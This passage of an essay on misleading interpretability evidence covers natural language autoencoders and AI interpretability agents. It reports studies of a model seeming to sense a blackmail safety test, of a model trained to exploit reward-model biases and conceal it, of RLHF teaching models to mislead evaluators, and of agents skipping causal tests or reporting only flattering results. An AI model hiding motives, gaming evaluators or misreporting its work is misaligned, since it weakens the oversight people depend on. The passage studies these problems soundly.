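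Hong and colleagues also interviewed 22 people who work with machine learning in industry and found that they use explanations partly to build trust between colleagues. Some data scientists in Kaur's survey similarly said they would use the plots to convince a customer. When someone accepts an explanation too easily and passes it on, it can mislead people who know less about the model.

### Expert readers of interpretability papers

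The experiments with brain images are weak evidence about the effect of pictures in interpretability papers. The text in those experiments already contained the information in the image, so the image gave readers little reason to change their minds. In interpretability papers, a feature visualization or a list of top-activating examples is often the main evidence for a claim. Readers should give it some weight, but the concern is that they give it too much. The brain-image studies are still evidence against the idea that a technical picture makes any text more believable.

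The results for text are more relevant, because interpretability also explains behavior in terms of smaller parts. Suppose a researcher finds a feature that is active when a chatbot refuses requests, names it the "refusal feature", and says the chatbot refused because this feature was active. Without an experiment showing that the feature causes refusals, the explanation only restates the observation, like the circular account of the curse of knowledge. Mentioning the feature's layer and number could make the explanation sound more informative, much as mentioning the frontal lobe did. The name alone may also make it more appealing, because people prefer explanations that include an empty label for the phenomenon, according to research cited in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*.

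The effect on specialists is less clear. Adding irrelevant neuroscience did not make explanations more convincing to neuroscientists, and adding a layer number may not make them more convincing to interpretability researchers. Specialists also usually read only one version of a paper, and the effect on ordinary readers was weaker when they saw only one version. But many people who rely on interpretability research, including engineers, managers and policymakers, are not specialists in it. The data scientists in Kaur's study knew machine learning well and still accepted plots that were wrong.

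Prior beliefs could affect specialists as much as anyone. A researcher who expects models to contain neat mechanisms may accept a clean diagram too quickly, and a skeptic may dismiss one that careful tests support.

A direct experiment could give interpretability researchers the same claim about a model, accompanied by a real diagram, an irrelevant one or none, and then ask them to predict the model's behavior on new inputs. A diagram of features from a network with random weights would work well as the irrelevant one, since Heap and colleagues found that such features can get label scores as high as those from a trained network. If the irrelevant diagram raised the researchers' confidence but not their accuracy, that would be much better evidence of seductive allure than the popularity of any particular example or image.

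## Activations translated into readable text

In the psychology experiments, a sentence of irrelevant neuroscience was more persuasive than a picture of a brain. Since May 2026, interpretability researchers have had a method whose output is entirely text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic trained one language model to turn an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, and another to turn the paragraphs back into the activation. They call the pair a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Its explanations have helped them trace real faults in models, but many of the specific claims in those explanations are false.

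### Training on the round trip

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from a few dictionary entries, while an NLA rebuilds it from a passage of fewer than 500 tokens. Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model under study.

The first half, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation. A language model normally converts each token of its prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. At one position in this prompt, the researchers replace that list with the activation h, and the verbalizer then writes an explanation z. The other half, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one h came from. It reads z and outputs an estimate of h, written AR(z).

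Training has two stages:

1. **Warm start.** An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each snippet stopped. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations at those points, and the reconstructor to recover the activations from the summaries.
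2. **Reinforcement learning.** The verbalizer writes new explanations, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that earn a high reward:

reward = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to reduce the same error. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the warm start.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by explained variance, as Korznikov and colleagues did for sparse autoencoders. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

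The reward depends only on the distance between two lists of numbers, not on whether the explanation matches the text the target model was reading or anything the model does next. An entirely false explanation could still earn a high reward if the reconstructor recovered the activation from it. Even the explanations' readability comes from the warm start and the penalty. In some early runs without a warm start, the explanations became garbled while the variance explained kept rising. But the warm start teaches the verbalizer to describe activations using another model's guesses about what a language model would be thinking, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

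### A rhyme changed from "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the method with the couplet about the starving rabbit, this time using Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the explanations mentioned a verse ending in "rabbit".

They checked this by steering. They edited one explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two results, and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

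h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the steering. When it was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some endings were muddled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme.

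A direction made from text about a mouse might make the word "mouse" more likely whether or not the model had planned anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and another of their experiments avoids the problem. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. The model gave odd numbers much more often, and steering with a random direction had less effect. The edit did not name the answer, so this is better evidence that the explanation described something the model used in choosing. But the behavior is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

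### The model that switched to Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian, and the explanations of its activations referred to Russian well before the answer began, even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model would switch to and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

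This suggested that something in training had taught the model to guess a user's "real" native language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language, and they later found such examples. This is the most independent of their checks, because the faulty data existed regardless of the NLA's output. It shows that NLA explanations can lead people to a fault they can confirm and fix, although one success does not show how often a hypothesis from an NLA is right.

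### Unspoken awareness of being tested

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But one explanation of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the model suspected a test, its good behavior is weaker evidence of what it would do in a real situation.

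No record exists of what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether signs of awareness rose and fell when they should. They generated explanations for 50 random tokens of the model's responses in each transcript. If a grading model found a reference to being tested in any of the 50, they counted the transcript as aware. They then made three comparisons:

- **Tests and real use.** More than 5 percent of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those, the model never mentioned being tested in its own words. In real coding sessions the figure was 2 out of 50, and both of those sessions were about designing evaluations.
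- **More realistic prompts.** Rewriting test prompts to resemble ordinary requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations they tried, although several of the differences were within noise.
- **Steering.** They added or subtracted a direction derived from a prompt that told the model it was being tested. The measure rose and fell accordingly.

The percentages are unreliable as absolute rates of test awareness. If a verbalizer mentioned tests by mistake in one explanation out of a thousand, independently each time, it would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 percent, of transcripts with 50 explanations each. The low rate in real use suggests that such mistakes do not explain the larger figures, unless they are more common on text that looks like a test. The measure can also be too low, as on the blackmail test, where it detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed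 it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend it only for comparing conditions.

Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), was worded less carefully. It reported that NLAs "indicate that Claude is aware it is being evaluated" on 26 percent of the problems in a coding benchmark, which presents the measure as an absolute rate. Its subtitle promised to turn "Claude's thoughts into text", and it described the method as speaking for itself, "literally". It also warned that explanations can be wrong, and that errors about a model's reasoning are harder to catch than errors about the text it read.

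Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use. But they point out that a state that tracks how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would differ in the same way, so calling the state a belief goes beyond the evidence. The steering comparison is less open to this objection because it doesn't change the prompt. However, adding a direction associated with testing could make the verbalizer write about tests regardless of what the model believes.

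### Which claims are reliable?

One explanation of the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which does not appear in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such inventions confabulations. To study confabulations, they ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each explanation into claims and check each claim against the text.

Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about details such as names and quotations. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, an explanation got the subject right but cited a source that the text did not mention. Claims that also appeared in the explanations of nearby tokens were more likely to be true. This makes repetition a useful check, but not an independent one, because the same verbalizer could repeat a mistake across similar activations.

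The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, though the pattern was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training, although the deletion results suggest that training should gradually eliminate them. The quality of the writing declined during training, but the explanations became more informative on all five of the researchers' tests. On one of them, the Opus 4.6 NLA improved only from 83 to 86 percent.

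These results cover only claims that a reader can check against the text. They don't show how often an explanation is wrong about what the model plans or suspects, which is what auditors most want to know.

### Useful explanations full of false details

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (September 2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues examined how explanations can be informative when so many of their details are wrong. They measured usefulness and accuracy separately. They tested usefulness by giving a language model only the explanation and asking it about the hidden text, for instance about its topic or tense, or which of ten passages came next. For accuracy, they had a language model compare every claim in the explanation with the text.

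Lek and colleagues tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. From the explanations alone, a language model picked the correct next passage 97 to 99 percent of the time. Yet the original text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 percent of the explanations' claims. In an example from an NLA they trained themselves, the text reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The explanation correctly conveys that the passage gives someone's real name, but the names it lists are "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". A reader could use it to guess what kind of sentence comes next and still be wrong about who the person is.

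These percentages are not error rates for claims about the model. An explanation might correctly report that the model expects a certain word next, and the judge could count this as unsupported because the word is not in the text yet, but that would not explain the invented names.

Lek and colleagues also used Anthropic's method to train NLAs for three open models. They found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate stayed flat. Both results may be right, since the studies used different models and judges, but neither study found a decline.

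Part of the problem is that the reward can ignore true information. All activations in this training have length 1. If μ is the average of the activations that fit an explanation, the smallest average error the reconstructor can achieve is

2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The four directions average to zero, so the error without an explanation is 2. A correct explanation of "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the explanation gets no credit.

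Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards explanations that help it remove the noise. The explanation "horizontal" now earns a reward because it helps the reconstructor distinguish a noisy "right" from a noisy "up".

| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims: Anthropic's method | Flow-NLA | Questions about the text answered correctly: Anthropic's method | Flow-NLA |
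|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA's explanations were about as useful and contained fewer unsupported claims, but the text still did not support most of their claims. The new reward does not check explanations against the text either, and Lek and colleagues concede that it could still favor false wording.

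### Checking one claim at a time

A high reconstruction score might still seem to vouch for the claims in an explanation. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this in July on one of the released NLAs by changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative. The effect of a claim is

r(z) − r(z with that claim changed)

where r is the similarity between the rebuilt and original activations, scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The explanations scored 0.84. Of 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1 percent lowered the score by more than 0.05 when Dingeto changed them.

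The true share is probably higher, because the score is not very sensitive. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, a related test detected that topic only 28 percent of the time. The score held up when Dingeto paraphrased the explanations but fell sharply when the content words were hidden, which suggests that it depends on the explanations' general meaning. The score is therefore very weak evidence for any particular name or number.

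Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial texts whose content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed a private code, in which the verbalizer used false wording that the reconstructor relied on. A separate reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's output relied on the wording much less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, reordering them and translating them into French, and the score dropped only slightly. Those tests could miss such a code. If the pair used "silver" to mean gold, for example, a French translation would still say silver. But Dingeto found the codes only in small models reading template text, so it is unclear whether large NLAs have them.

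Dingeto's remedy is to change how the target model is trained. During training, simple classifiers learn to read chosen facts from the model's activations, which pushes the model to keep those facts easy to read. A new classifier, called a probe, can then directly check individual claims that a verbalizer makes about those facts. In a small language model, the probe scored a true claim above a false one 96 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent without the extra training. The method only works for facts that someone chose in advance, and an auditor looking for an unexpected motive would not know which facts to choose.

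### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld published a more general argument in October. They imagine an explanation that says a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that this state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation and the second explains what it does. If the first part is enough to rebuild the activation, someone could replace the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class without changing the score. If the second part does affect the reconstruction, the score depends on how close it brings the estimate to the activation, and false wording can also bring it closer.

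This argument about the reconstruction score is sound, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely agree, since they treat explanations as hypotheses and test them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice is less useful in the cases where people most need it. When a model switches to Russian, researchers can look for faulty training data that would explain the switch, but they have no record of a deployed model's hidden goals or deceptions to compare an explanation with.

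That objection is a little too strong, because researchers can test what an explanation predicts. Šekrst and Geld themselves suggest editing the explanatory part, steering the model with the difference, and checking whether its behavior changes as the claim implies. The experiment with rewards and penalties did this. Šekrst and Geld also want the identifying and explanatory parts reported separately, with untested explanations marked as hypotheses. They would publish the rate of false claims about the text as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims about the model, though the second rate could be lower.

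### Evidence from audits

The best evidence that NLAs can reveal a hidden motive comes from a model whose motive was known. Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model learned about these biases from documents describing a fictional Oxford study, and also learned to conceal what it was doing. AI agents then tried to work out why it behaved oddly. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time without access to the model's training data, compared with less than 3 percent for agents without an NLA, even with other interpretability tools.

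The NLA's explanations sometimes named the fictional study, while features from a sparse autoencoder pointed only to individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. This is an advantage for NLAs. The NLA's own training text did not include the study, although the NLA began as a copy of the model that had read about it. Confabulation alone would be very unlikely to produce the name of the right study.

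But the agents still failed at least 85 percent of the time. The researchers had placed the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a relevant feature, and the text from NLAs at a later layer did not mention reward models. They had also revised the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which is reasonable but favors tools like NLAs. Because NLAs invent details, how often an agent using one would accuse an innocent model matters as much as the success rate. The game could not measure this because the model always had a hidden motive.

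Anthropic has also used NLAs to audit models before release. In one test of Opus 4.6, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. That conclusion depends more on the NLA's wording than the account of the arithmetic does.

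In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained why Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into near-term safety work. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly. NLAs do inspect activations, but they generate hundreds of tokens about each one, and when Anthropic introduced them in May it considered them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. It also said it tried to corroborate NLA findings with independent methods before fully trusting them.

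## Evidence chosen and written by AI agents

An interpretability agent is a language model that can run experiments on another model, use the results to choose the next experiment, and write a conclusion with supporting evidence. Unlike a natural language autoencoder, which describes whichever activation a researcher gives it, an agent also decides what to look at. These agents often reach the same conclusions as experts. But in tests in 2026, they sometimes did so without running the experiments that would justify those conclusions, and human reviewers missed many of the faults in their work.

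### How the agents work

MAIA, an agent from 2024, explained neurons in image networks using a version of GPT-4 that could see images and call a set of tools. It often began with the 15 photographs that activated a neuron most and guessed what the neuron responded to. It then tested the guess by generating new images or editing existing ones, for example by comparing a bow tie on a pet with a bow tie on a child. If the activations didn't fit, it revised the guess. Finally, it wrote a description and a short label.

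MAIA improved on labeling from top examples alone because it made test images after forming a hypothesis. Its descriptions predicted activations better than those of an earlier system that saw only top examples, and often about as well as descriptions by human experts. But MAIA also chose which results to record in its log. Its developers found that it still needed supervision because it tended to favor evidence for its hypotheses and to draw conclusions from a few images.

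Newer systems study language models and split the work between agents. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses one agent to find features and another to explain them. The system in *Mechanist* (2026) needs only a topic from its user. One agent proposes hypotheses, another tests them with a library of 32 interpretability methods, and a third checks the results and sends faulty work back.

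### Six circuits that people had already explained

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues tested whether an agent could reproduce experts' conclusions about six circuits. They told the agent which parts of the model belonged to each circuit, and the agent had to work out what each part did.

| Task | Model | Parts to explain | Groups in the published explanation |
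|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion (IOI) | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Name completion (IOI) | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Completing a range of years | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 feed-forward layers | 2 |
| Completing an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Recalling an object's color | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Recalling which object is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, could inspect a head's attention, patch activations, and convert a part's output into predictions of the next token. In each round it interpreted the latest results, wrote several hypotheses, and chose more experiments. It made 6,382 tool calls, and each analysis of a part took an average of 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds. GPT-5 then matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the published descriptions.

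The agent's explanations agreed with the experts' often enough to look competitive, though they rarely matched perfectly. Some matches were easy. In the task about years, one published group contains only feed-forward layers and the other only attention heads. A random guess would put a part in the right group half the time, and someone who knew what heads and feed-forward layers generally do could probably sort all 12 parts without any experiments.

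Haklay and colleagues also gave the same language model a fixed batch of results and asked it to explain each part in a single pass. It did about as well as the agent. The agent's experiments were often sensible. For instance, to test whether a name-completion head responds only to people, the agent wrote a sentence about a company sending a proposal to a client. But these experiments did not consistently improve the score. Either they added little on these tasks, or comparing final answers does not detect what they added.

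### What the agent remembered

The agent may also have known some of the answers in advance. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the name-completion circuit, it listed the heads and their roles without running an experiment. During the analysis, it had not mentioned recognizing the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the published ones, so a reader of its reports would have had little reason to suspect that it knew the circuit. Claude did not recognize the study of objects in boxes, but it could still guess a procedure much like the one the experts had described.

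To test how much the model relied on memory, they mixed its experimental results with a randomly shuffled version of the same results:

result shown = (1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

Memory alone can't explain the success of the agent and the single-pass version, because both did much worse when the noise parameter α was above 0.7. Noise should barely affect the score if the model only repeated the published circuit from memory.

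At lower levels of noise the scores hardly changed. That could be because of memory, or because the real pattern was still visible. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the right name and the noise level α is 0.6. The right name appears with a weight of about 0.36, and a random token with about 0.54. In a single sentence the random token looks more important, but over ten sentences only the right name recurs. The drop at high noise doesn't rule out a role for memory, since false data may override what a model has memorized.

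### Errors in the experts' labels

Some of the agent's disagreements with the experts raised doubts about the experts' conclusions. A published study had labeled one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of general text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. The label might fit better on the sentences in the original study. But a test that treats published labels as correct would penalize an agent for questioning this one.

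In the task about objects in boxes, experts had named 40 heads "value fetchers", which are supposed to attend to the object in the box that the prompt asks about. Haklay and colleagues tested these heads on 500 examples. According to their figures, 28 of the 40 gave the right object the most attention in fewer than half of the examples, and one did so in only 2 percent. A head could still help retrieve the object without meeting this criterion, but the name does not describe all 40 equally well.

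The agent's own reports could also include unsupported explanations. In one run, it concluded that a name-completion head identifies human recipients and fails on non-human ones, then wrote that this specialization "makes evolutionary sense" because human interactions are reciprocal. None of its experiments concerned evolution. The remark only makes the conclusion sound better explained, much like the irrelevant neuroscience in the psychology experiments.

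Haklay and colleagues suggest a test that needs no published labels. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so the size of the change can serve as a distance between them. Let a be a head's average distance from the others in its group, and b its average distance from the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

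which is positive if the head is closer to its own group. In the five tasks they tested this way, the average score was between 0.02 and 0.21 for the experts' groups, between −0.13 and 0.07 for the agent's, and between −0.28 and −0.18 for random groups. The agent had found some real structure, but less than the experts.

They propose using the score to choose the best of several runs. On acronyms, the agent's runs averaged −0.02, but its best run scored 0.30, well above the experts' 0.16. Choosing that run is reasonable, but reporting 0.30 as the agent's performance would be circular analysis, because the run was chosen for its score.

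### Right answers without a causal test

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) reduced the problems of memory and doubtful labels by using 84 small networks trained to follow known programs. Their agent, HYVE, observes one part of a network, proposes what it does, and tests the proposal by intervening. They ran it with four language models and had it assign each of 163 parts to one of five roles. The best model was right 79 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for always choosing the most common role. Another model correctly identified what the whole network does in 83 percent of cases.

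The three strongest models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fit their observations, but they had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but its code ran without errors only 52 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose tests were weaker. In one run, a model proposed that a part of the network it was studying detects spam by combining information from earlier words. Its test could show that the part affected the output, but not that it combined information. After three unsuccessful rounds, HYVE keeps its latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation, so some of its explanations have never passed a test.

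Khan and colleagues then gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without HYVE's fixed procedure. It described the individual parts less accurately, but it identified the overall task as often as HYVE did when using the same language model. A reader could not have told from its correct answers alone how it had reached them. Khan and colleagues found in its logs that it had run a causal test in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 cases it had only observed the network, and in four it had inferred the task from the sample inputs and outputs without loading the network.

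A model's benchmark score is also a poor guide to how well it will explain a real language model. In a study of ten parts of Llama-3-8B that are involved in addition, human raters judged eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions correct and none wrong. They judged one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's descriptions correct and seven wrong, although it had written the best explanations on the benchmark. Gemini often mistook a signal that merely accompanied the answer for a cause of it.

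### Two graphs out of a thousand

AI models can also choose which findings people look at. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automated the sorting of a graph's features into named groups. GPT-5 mini describes each feature based on five texts that activate it, then groups the descriptions. This costs a few cents for a small graph, while a person can take one to two hours.

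The researchers filtered out prompts with uninteresting next words, then ran the system on 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia. GPT-5.4 rated how interesting the annotated graphs were, and the researchers used its ratings to pick ten to read themselves. The paper presents two of those ten, or 0.2 percent of the graphs the system annotated.

One of the two comes from the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which the small model Gemma-2-2B continued with "Fork". Many features with descriptions about rivers were active, although the text mentions no water. The model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River", and Patel and colleagues suggest that it was planning ahead. A simpler explanation is that the model may only have been choosing its next word. A feature that promotes "Fork" might be active mostly in texts about rivers, and a description based on five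 of those texts would probably mention rivers. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to suppress the features and check whether "River" becomes less likely even when "Fork" is already in place.

The other graph comes from a sentence about an Academy Award for the film *La Maison en Petits Cubes*. It has separate groups of features for animated films, documentaries and other award categories, which suggests that the model represents several possible continuations in parallel.

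Selecting for interest can also select for mistakes, because a wrong description may make an ordinary graph look surprising. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of the 1,000 graphs are truly surprising and another 50 only look surprising because of bad descriptions. If the rating model can't tell them apart, about three of the ten it passes on will be real:

10 × 20 / (20 + 50) ≈ 2.9

Patel and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, but they reported every stage of the selection, called the search a proof of concept, and described the whole method as a way to generate hypotheses. Showing the two most interesting graphs is reasonable for that purpose.

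They also ran a systematic test on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about countries. In 97 cases, the system found a group of features for the intermediate step, such as "Texas". They attributed two of the three failures to the system missing suitable features, and the third to the graph containing none. GPT-5 mini is given the question and the model's likely answers, which could have biased it towards finding a group for Texas. But suppressing the groups generally made the right answer less likely and strengthening them made it more likely, so the features did affect the answer. This is good evidence that the system works on simple two-step questions. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture what researchers already knew about the model's method.

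Patel and colleagues also compared the system's groups with human ones on 15 graphs. Given a description of a group, a language model had to pick the description of one of the group's features from a list of ten. It succeeded 81 percent of the time with groups the system had made from each graph's 50 most influential features, and 67 percent of the time with human groups. This test favors the system because the system had formed its groups by comparing such descriptions. When the language model had to pick out texts that activate a group, the two kinds of group scored almost the same.

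Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested automatically grouped features more thoroughly. They grouped features by their responses to several related prompts, then tried to make Gemma-2-2B replace one state's capital with another's by suppressing the first state's features and strengthening the second's. They did this for all 2,450 ordered pairs of US states and published a chart that includes the failures. The change worked for 72.8 percent of pairs, compared with 0.7 percent for random features from the same layers and 4.2 percent for features chosen only for their influence.

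These are best-case figures, because they count a pair as a success if any of several combinations of groups worked. But the random features had the same advantage. The method was mostly less successful outside the domain in which Birardi and Paulo had developed it. Its success rate was 41.7 percent for company founders and 18.9 percent for painters' first names, although it did slightly better on book authors (77.8 percent) than in the original domain. These results show much more about the method's reliability than a few well-chosen graphs would.

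### How well people judge the results

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) measured how many faults expert reviewers miss. They collected 30 pieces of interpretability research with code and data, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. Three of the authors acted as the experts, and one of them reviewed each piece by going through a checklist and trying to reproduce the results. The reviews took 2.2 hours on average and found 87 faults in total. An AI reviewer that used the same checklist and ran the code found 67 of these and 51 others. If all the faults are genuine, the experts found 87 out of 138, or 63 percent.

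The true share may be higher. The AI reviewer examined each piece three times, and Bai and colleagues counted a fault if any run reported it, so the count probably includes some false alarms. The experts rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they had helped develop the tool.

Many of the faults were ordinary programming problems, such as missing software packages, which also occurred in human work, but others affected the evidence. One agent studied how a model completes acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66 as support for the circuit. The AI reviewer repeated the study and got 0.72. Bai and colleagues found that the results differed because the agent had calculated the correlation on only a subset of the examples. The full set gave a higher correlation, so the agent had not picked flattering examples, but readers of its report would have been equally unaware of the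 selection if it had.

The AI reviewer agreed with the experts on more than 80 percent of judgments when it could run the code, but on only about 45 percent when it could not or when it saw only the final report. Bai and colleagues did not test people this way, but people who read only the report would probably also do worse.

A finding can also impress experts and then fail a test. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared hypotheses about how AI agents' behavior changes during training. Some came from a language model's summaries and others from sparse autoencoder features. Experts rated whether each hypothesis was worth exploring and how easily they could apply it to a new example. They rated the language model's hypotheses highest. The researchers then tested whether knowing a hypothesis helped an observer tell early training from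 late training. Only 21 percent of the language model's hypotheses passed, the lowest share of any source. The experts hadn't rated whether the hypotheses were true, so the test doesn't contradict their ratings, but the ratings were a poor guide to which source was most reliable.

Training can make this problem worse. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied models trained to win human approval. The training made the models' answers more convincing to evaluators with limited time, but not more often correct. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 points on programming problems. Many agents run on language models that have had some training of this kind, though the study did not test interpretability reports.

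### From human selection to automated selection

None of these studies measured whether examples chosen by an agent mislead readers more than examples chosen by a person. The case for concern is an inference from the human record, in which names based on top examples often failed on other data even though the people who chose them were acting in good faith. An agent that looks for the clearest examples can make the same mistake, and it can search through far more material. Suppose an agent runs 14 experiments on a part of a model that does nothing of interest, and each has a 5 percent chance of seeming to support its hypothesis. The chance that at least one does is

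1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51 percent

If the report includes only that experiment, the evidence will look sound. This is only an illustration, because real agents' experiments are not independent tests with a fixed error rate, but the chance of a misleading result rises with every experiment the report leaves out.

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that language models may report only positive results or adapt their explanations to what they think the user wants. They also warn that an automated analysis can look rigorous enough for researchers to trust it too much. These risks are plausible. For example, a reader could overlook that Claude Code's explanations were untested. But the survey does not measure how often these problems occur in interpretability research.

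Agents also have the advantage that their prompts, code and failed experiments can all be logged automatically. Human researchers rarely keep a full record of the neurons they looked at before choosing one to show. Khan and colleagues could count the missing causal tests only because they had such logs, and Bai and colleagues found from the code that a correlation covered only some of the examples.

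## Random samples, blind ratings and other reporting rules

Readers can judge a selected example only if they know how the researcher chose it. Some reporting rules require researchers to disclose this, and others take the choice away from them. Most come from older fields, such as brain imaging and economics, and following them means giving up time, statistical power or a tidy exhibit.

### Fifty random features or the best ten

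The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has a sparse autoencoder with 10,000 features, draws 50 at random, and finds that 35 of them have a clear meaning. The best estimate for the whole dictionary is 70 percent. Another draw would contain different features, so the estimate needs an interval. For a share p in a sample of n, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) is

[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

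With z = 1.96, which gives a 95 percent interval, the range is about 56 to 81 percent.

A second researcher searches all 10,000 features and publishes the ten clearest. Readers can conclude only that between 0.1 and 100 percent of the features are clear. If the researcher doesn't report how many features were searched, readers can't calculate even the lower figure. The number is easy to report if the researcher recorded it during the search.

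Random sampling takes more work. Quadrupling the sample to 200 features only narrows the interval to 63–76 percent, about half its previous width. Random samples also usually miss rare features. If one feature in 10,000 matters for safety, a sample of 50 has a 0.5 percent chance of including it. Researchers therefore still need to search for interesting features, but they can report a random sample alongside what they find.

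Researchers often don't follow these rules. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, warns that many interpretability findings rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative judgments, which raises concerns about cherry-picking.

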